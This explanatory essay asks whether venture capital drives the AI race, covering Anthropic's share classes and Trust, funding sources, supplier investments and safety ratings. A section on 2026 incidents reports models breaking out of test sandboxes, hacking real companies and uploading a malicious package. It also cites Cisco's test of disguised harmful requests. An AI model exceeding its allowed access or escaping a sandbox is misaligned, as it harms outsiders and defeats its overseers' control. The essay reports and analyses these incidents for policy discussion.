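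*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the more basic objection that shareholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust. Anthropic had said only that this would take a very large majority, and had not published the details. The company's charter before the listing gave shareholders no way to override the Trust without its consent, so loops concluded that the shareholders' power must be in the Trust's own agreement, which was not public.

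### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic (2026) completed its stock-market listing on November 20, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total. The listing came with a new share for the founders, meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

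| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
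| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Public investors in Anthropic can't win a general shareholder vote against the founders as long as most of the founders agree with each other. The founders have this power even though the seven of them own roughly a tenth of the company, based on the share counts reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

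The founders' special share has no vote on the Trust's directors, so the founders could not use it to remove those directors for wanting to delay a model. The directors could outvote the founders on the board and, if necessary, dismiss Amodei as chief executive. The Trust can't order a delay itself, but it can replace its directors with people who would. Under the filing, the Trust gets a majority of the board seats, but it has to keep them filled to be sure of a majority of the votes.

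The founders and the Trust's directors can also block each other from selling the company or changing its charter. Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a charter change.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust would be weakest in the kind of conflict that OpenAI's board lost in 2023, when nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees might not even need to threaten to resign. Fried had assumed in June that investors held the power to end the Trust, so the listing seems to have moved at least some of that power to the founders and staff.

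Outside investors have the most influence when the founders disagree. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If holders of 60 percent of the Class A votes supported a merger that the founders were split over, perhaps for safety reasons, the merger would win 60 percent of the total vote, though the board would still have to approve it.

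The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. After that, Class A shareholders would decide general votes, but the Trust would still elect most of the directors because its share has no expiry date.

This structure protects Anthropic's managers from venture funds and stock-market investors better than almost any ordinary startup's structure would. It does much less to protect safety work from the managers. Each co-founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which reduces but doesn't eliminate their personal interest in a high share price.

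Anthropic's legal structure leaves its suppliers with informal power. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes, but Anthropic has agreed to buy more than $200 billion of computing power from them. They could pressure Anthropic by delaying chips, though they would risk losing one of their largest customers.

### A sample of two

Weiss warns that two companies are too few to separate the effect of legal structure from whatever else makes each company unusual. Founders worried about safety started both OpenAI and Anthropic, so either company might have made the same careful decisions if it had been an ordinary corporation. Neither Anthropic's Trust nor the OpenAI Foundation is publicly known to have stopped a launch. That could mean they are ineffective, or that managers don't propose launches they expect either body to reject.

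The two companies show that investors will sometimes accept these structures. Spark Capital led the round in which Anthropic created the Trust, and public investors later bought shares that gave them almost no control. But investors were competing to put money into both companies. Weiss thinks an average AI startup would find an unusual structure too expensive, because investors rely on ordinary control rights to protect themselves and because startups that can't pay well use shares with unlimited gains to help them hire.

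There is little evidence on whether such structures make it harder to raise money. Weiss cites a study that counted 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations from 2013 to 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture investments overall. The low number could mean investors avoid such companies, or just that few founders choose the form. According to Gioino, two prominent former OpenAI executives, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, gave outsiders no comparable power over investors when they started their own companies. They could probably have raised money on unusual terms, so lack of bargaining power may not be the only reason such structures are rare.

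Weiss suggests a cheaper option for small companies, in which a professional firm could supply independent overseers to many startups. The firm would build up expertise that a startup couldn't afford alone. But if the startups could choose and dismiss the firm, it could lose customers by stopping too many launches. The companies that test AI models for the laboratories have the same problem.

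## Would AI companies race without venture capital?

OpenAI and Anthropic needed outside money to grow, but much of it did not come from venture funds. Technology companies, governments and stock-market investors now finance a large part of the AI industry, and Google and Meta pay for their AI work out of advertising profits. If Google and Meta race just as hard as OpenAI and Anthropic, venture capital can't be the main reason for the race.

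### Who pays for AI now

Startups worldwide raised $698 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). US startups raised $515.8 billion of that, and AI companies took a record 82.7 percent of the US money. Two other counts add up to a somewhat higher worldwide total of about $731 billion. KPMG (2026) put the first half at $560.4 billion, and *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (Financial News, 2026) put the next three months at $170.9 billion.

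A few very large rounds account for much of the venture money going to AI. US startups raised $412.7 billion in the first half of the year, 86 percent of it for AI, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). KPMG lists first-quarter rounds of $122 billion for OpenAI, $30.6 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for xAI, and Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May. Those four rounds make up 58 percent of the US total for the first half. In the third quarter, which had no rounds of that size, AI's share of US funding fell to about 69 percent, judging by the difference between the nine-month and six-month figures. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives a similar share worldwide.

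These statistics count money that young private companies raise, whoever supplies it, so if Amazon buys shares in OpenAI, that counts as venture funding. Rounds with at least one corporate investor made up 21.1 percent of US deals in the first half of 2026 but 82.6 percent of their value. The share of value exaggerates the corporate investors' role because it includes money that other investors put into those rounds.

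The two largest rounds had very different backers.

| Source of money | OpenAI, $122 billion | Anthropic, $65 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip companies | Amazon up to $50 billion, Nvidia $30 billion, Microsoft an undisclosed sum | $15 billion from cloud companies, plus undisclosed sums from Micron, Samsung and SK hynix |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | None announced |
| Venture funds and other fund managers | Andreessen Horowitz, TPG, T. Rowe Price and others | Sequoia, Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Fidelity and others |
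| Sovereign funds | MGX of Abu Dhabi | GIC and Temasek of Singapore, MGX |

Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The Information reported that Amazon was paying only $15 billion at first and that SoftBank would pay in three instalments. All the other investors together supplied about a tenth of the round, so carried interest and ten-year fund lives shaped the incentives behind only a small part of it.

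Anthropic relied much more on financial investors, who seem to have supplied most of the $50 billion that did not come from cloud companies. Anthropic (2026) said the money would pay for safety and interpretability research, more computing power and larger product lines, but did not say how it would be divided. Several of these investors are not venture funds either. Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, for example, mostly manage savings for the public and usually charge a percentage of the money they manage instead of a share of the profit.

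If every venture fund had refused to take part, OpenAI could still have raised most of its round, while Anthropic might have raised much less. But this comparison understates what venture capital did for both companies, because large corporate investors mostly arrived once a laboratory had a promising model or a valuable product, and venture funds helped some laboratories reach that stage.

Sovereign funds invest a country's money and don't have to return it within ten years, so they could in principle wait for slow safety research. But they may also want something other than profit, such as data centres at home or early access to the technology, and neither gives a laboratory a reason to slow down.

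Debt creates different incentives because a lender earns the same interest whether a company is modestly or enormously successful. In the earlier launch example, a lender would much prefer the careful plan, with its 60 percent chance of success, to the fast plan, with its 5 percent chance. However, a company that owes interest every quarter can't wait long for revenue. US startups borrowed $64.7 billion through just 280 loans in the first half of 2026, including a $20 billion refinancing for SpaceX, according to PitchBook-NVCA. OpenAI had a credit line of about $4.7 billion when its round closed but had not used it, according to Converge Digest.

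Profits from other businesses can fund AI on a scale similar to venture capital. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital investments in 2025 and Meta spent about $72 billion, mostly on data centres and computers, though some of these serve search and advertising. US AI startups raised a total of $209 billion that year.

### When a supplier invests in its customer

Amazon and Nvidia sell computing power and chips to OpenAI, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as sales. OpenAI's deal included large commitments to use Nvidia's next generation of chips and a wider agreement with Amazon's cloud business, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*.

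Suppose a chip company buys $10 billion of a laboratory's shares, and the laboratory spends all of it on the company's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chip company has spent a net $3 billion on the shares. If they then lose 70 percent of their value, it breaks even, while a venture fund that bought the same shares for $10 billion would lose $7 billion.

The chip company's profit on the sale helps offset the risk of its investment only if the laboratory would not have bought the chips otherwise. If other investors would have paid for the same order, the chip company would have made its $7 billion profit anyway, and the investment has to earn a return on its own. Nobody outside these companies knows how many of the sales depend on the investments. Critics worry that the deals make demand for AI look stronger than it is, since part of a supplier's revenue began as its own money.

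If a laboratory stops training larger models for a year, its shares may lose value for every shareholder, but a chip supplier that holds shares also loses sales. The supplier earns the same from chips that run safety experiments as from chips that train a more powerful model, so it would probably object to a slowdown but not to a laboratory spending more of its computing power on safety.

Suppliers also invest in competing laboratories. Amazon has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. An investor with shares in several laboratories loses less when one beats another, so it might be less eager for any of them to rush. But Amazon and Nvidia would both sell more if all the laboratories raced harder. Rivals can also have close ties with each other. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns xAI.

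### SpaceX and Anthropic go public

SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion in early 2026 and went public in June. According to KPMG, the listing raised $75 billion, or $85.7 billion including extra shares its banks had an option to buy. Most of SpaceX's business is rockets and satellites, so investors were not investing in AI alone.

Anthropic followed in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Extra shares brought the total to the $93.5 billion that Anthropic reported when it completed the sale. The shares began trading at $111.50, 34 percent above the offering price, which put the company on course for a value of about $2 trillion. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

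Once a company is listed, venture funds can sell their shares, usually after a waiting period, so their influence on it shrinks. The company still faces pressure to grow. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) argues that companies with multi-trillion-dollar valuations have to keep offering better models to justify them. High valuations can also fall. Only three of the ten largest earlier listings by US technology companies were worth more a year later, according to PitchBook-NVCA, and a falling share price could make it harder to keep staff who are paid partly in shares.

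### What happens to research after a listing

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) examines how a stock-market listing changes a company's research. Companies often list just after a breakthrough, when their research is likely to become less impressive anyway, so simply comparing listed and private companies would be misleading.

Bernstein instead compared US companies that applied to list between 1985 and 2003 and either completed the listing or withdrew and stayed private. After applying, a company usually spends a couple of months gauging investors' interest, and it is more likely to withdraw if the stock market falls during that time. Suppose two similar companies apply a few months apart, and the Nasdaq drops 15 percent just after the second one applies. The drop may stop the second company from listing, but it is unlikely to affect the quality of its research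 several years later in any other way. Bernstein used these market movements to estimate the effect of listing itself.

Over the following five years, companies that listed produced about as many patents as they would have otherwise, but other inventors cited those patents about 40 percent less. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The listed companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' technology.

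One possible reason is that managers of listed companies avoid research that could fail in public. Bernstein found that the decline was smaller when the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to fire. Inventors may also leave because a listing lets them sell their shares and start something new.

If the result holds for AI, a newly listed laboratory might lose some of the people behind its most original safety research, and might choose projects likely to succeed rather than a five-year attempt to understand how models think. But the same forces would also weaken original capabilities research, which could slow the race a little. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

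Bernstein's evidence also fits Anthropic poorly. It measures patents, which are a minor part of AI research, and most of the companies studied were far smaller than Anthropic. Anthropic's founders can also outvote public shareholders, so shareholders can't easily punish them for a failed project. Bernstein's evidence suggests that this should weaken the effect. Losing rich employees seems a more realistic danger, because many of Anthropic's researchers could now afford to stop working.

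### Laboratories with different backers

If venture capital were the main cause of haste, labs funded by corporate profits should release models more slowly and take more care. Google, however, releases models quickly. In November 2026 it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Meta released three new models between October 12 and November 9.

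Google, which makes huge profits, has also pushed venture-backed OpenAI to move faster. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and within two weeks Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was in a "code red" and postponed other projects to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

Two Chinese laboratories with different funding also released models at a similar pace. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose profits paid for its early models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company had no immediate plan to seek outside money, but KPMG lists a $7.4 billion DeepSeek round in the second quarter of 2026. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, raised money from venture funds, large technology companies and local governments before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. During 2025 DeepSeek released a new or updated main model roughly every two months,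 and Z.ai released models about as often in the second half of that year.

Counting releases is a crude measure of racing. One company may release four small updates while another spends the same months on one large one, and a company that tests its models quickly and well can release often without cutting corners.

Safety ratings allow a more direct comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned to pause development of the most powerful AI, bases its ratings on public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts used 35 indicators to grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment, harm from current products, governance and plans for controlling far more capable systems. The institute then combined the grades into a score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

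| Company | Main source of money at the time | First plan for handling severe risks | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Venture and other funds, cloud companies | September 2023 | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, SoftBank, venture and other funds | December 2023 | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits | May 2024 | C (2.08) |
| xAI | Venture and other funds, Elon Musk | Draft in February 2025 | D (1.17) |
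| Z.ai | Venture funds, technology companies, local governments | None published | D (1.12) |
| Meta | Its own profits | February 2025 | D (1.10) |
| DeepSeek | A hedge fund's profits | None published | D (1.02) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba's profits | None published | D− (0.98) |

The four companies with venture money averaged 1.8, and the other four averaged 1.3. This is the opposite of what we would expect if venture capital made companies neglect safety, but the sample is tiny, and scores varied more within each group than between the two. Anthropic and xAI both raised billions from funds, yet Anthropic's score was more than twice xAI's. Founders' beliefs probably explain more of that difference than investors do. Nationality also matters, because the three Chinese companies had three of the four lowest scores, regardless of who funded them.

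The ratings reward openness, so a company that does good work privately can get a poor grade. No company scored above a D for its plans to control systems much more capable than people, which suggests the leaders did well only compared with the others. The grades may also be out of date, because five of these companies had fuller safety plans by the summer of 2026.

In January 2025, Cisco's security researchers tested models' behaviour instead of companies' documents, using 50 harmful requests disguised to get around each model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1 complied with all of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 96 percent and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with 64 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 86 percent, but its newer o1-preview complied with 26 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 36 percent. Fifty requests is a small test, and all these models are now old. The gap between OpenAI's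 two models shows that a company's results can change a lot without a change in ownership.

AI companies don't always follow their published safety policies closely, whether or not they rely on venture capital. Google, backed by Alphabet's profits, and xAI, backed by venture investors, both signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't begin publishing the usual safety report until weeks later, and 60 British politicians accused it of breaking its commitments. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for publishing a final safety plan.

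### Models that broke into real systems

In 2026, models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. It had told its models that they were working in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where people outside the test could have downloaded it.

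In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents on the models' behaviour as well as the setup. The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real but gave it too little weight and carried on recklessly with their tasks. Anthropic found no sign in these four cases that the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked other systems. Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Google's models had entered the systems of three companies.

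Two of these four developers relied on outside investors and two on their own profits, so this kind of failure can happen without venture capital. We can't tell from these incidents whether venture capital makes such failures more common, because the number found depends on how many tests each developer ran and how hard it looked. Four incidents in 10,000 tests, for example, is a much lower rate than three in 100. The four companies also competed with each other and tested similar abilities, so rushing to keep up with each other or overlooking the same problems could explain all the cases.

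These incidents harmed outsiders, which makes them a better test of safety than most product failures. The harm also became public, so the companies had a selfish reason to respond. Anthropic later put its models in a deliberately weakened test environment and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic made this improvement in a few months while preparing its stock-market listing.

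### Did venture-backed companies start the race?

Google and Meta may race today only because startups forced them to. If so, comparing laboratories in 2026 would miss venture capital's effect, because it funded the startups that made it harder for every other company to be cautious.

Google's history supports this. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google was still holding back LaMDA, the model that Character.AI's founders had worked on, partly over safety concerns. Within weeks, Google's managers declared a "code red". The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to show more than 20 new AI products that year, had created a "green lane" to speed up fairness and ethics reviews, and intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

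Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in stock-market value in a day after an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope. Google opened Bard to the public in March anyway. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled a risk evaluation's finding that it wasn't ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. Google seems to have feared falling behind more than it feared stock-market investors' reaction to another visible mistake.

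Meta needed less outside pressure to release a model. It released Galactica, a model for writing scientific text, two weeks before ChatGPT, and withdrew it after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. After ChatGPT's success, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created a new product group for generative AI. In November 2023, Meta broke up its responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI work, though it said they would continue to work on preventing harm.

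OpenAI was a newcomer when it started the race with ChatGPT, but most of its funding had come from Microsoft, a listed company with large profits, rather than from venture funds. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 and reportedly about $2 billion more by the launch, whereas Khosla Ventures, OpenAI's first venture investor, had put in $50 million. Microsoft also added to the pressure by putting a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

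Anthropic says it trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Much of the company's money then came from people who had said they were worried about AI risk, including Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. A young company with private investors could evidently hold back a model when its founders wanted to and those investors didn't object. But OpenAI reportedly hurried to launch ChatGPT partly because rivals might release chatbots first.

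There is therefore a stronger case for blaming newcomers than for blaming venture funds in particular. A newcomer has less to lose from a risky launch, and established companies then feel they have to follow. Venture capital is the usual way to pay for newcomers, and in the race models, extra competitors can make everyone less careful. Without venture capital, there would probably be fewer laboratories, and the race might have started later. It still seems very likely that it would have started, since Microsoft was willing to pay for it and Meta was already releasing models.

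Cutting off venture capital now would do much less. It would hurt new laboratories most and leave Google, Meta, Microsoft and the newly listed companies with fewer challengers. That might slow the race, but those companies could still afford to race each other.

### National rivalry

Governments can also push AI companies to hurry. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its local governments have invested in laboratories such as Z.ai. In a 2026 post that Mills quotes, President Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He also said he would not slow AI down. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons without venture investors, so rivalry between countries can be enough to drive a dangerous race.

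After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman called it impressive and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". A company funded by a Chinese hedge fund had given OpenAI, one of the world's best-funded startups, a reason to launch sooner. But Altman might have said the same about a new American rival, so the episode is evidence of competition in general as much as of national rivalry.

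National rivalry had little to do with the launch of ChatGPT or with Google's response, in which American companies were worried about each other. It does help explain why governments hesitate to impose limits, because they may fear that slowing their own companies would let another country's companies overtake them. Companies that don't want strict rules have an interest in encouraging that fear. They can warn legislators about China whether or not China influences their own plans, and investors who would lose money from a slowdown can repeat the warning.
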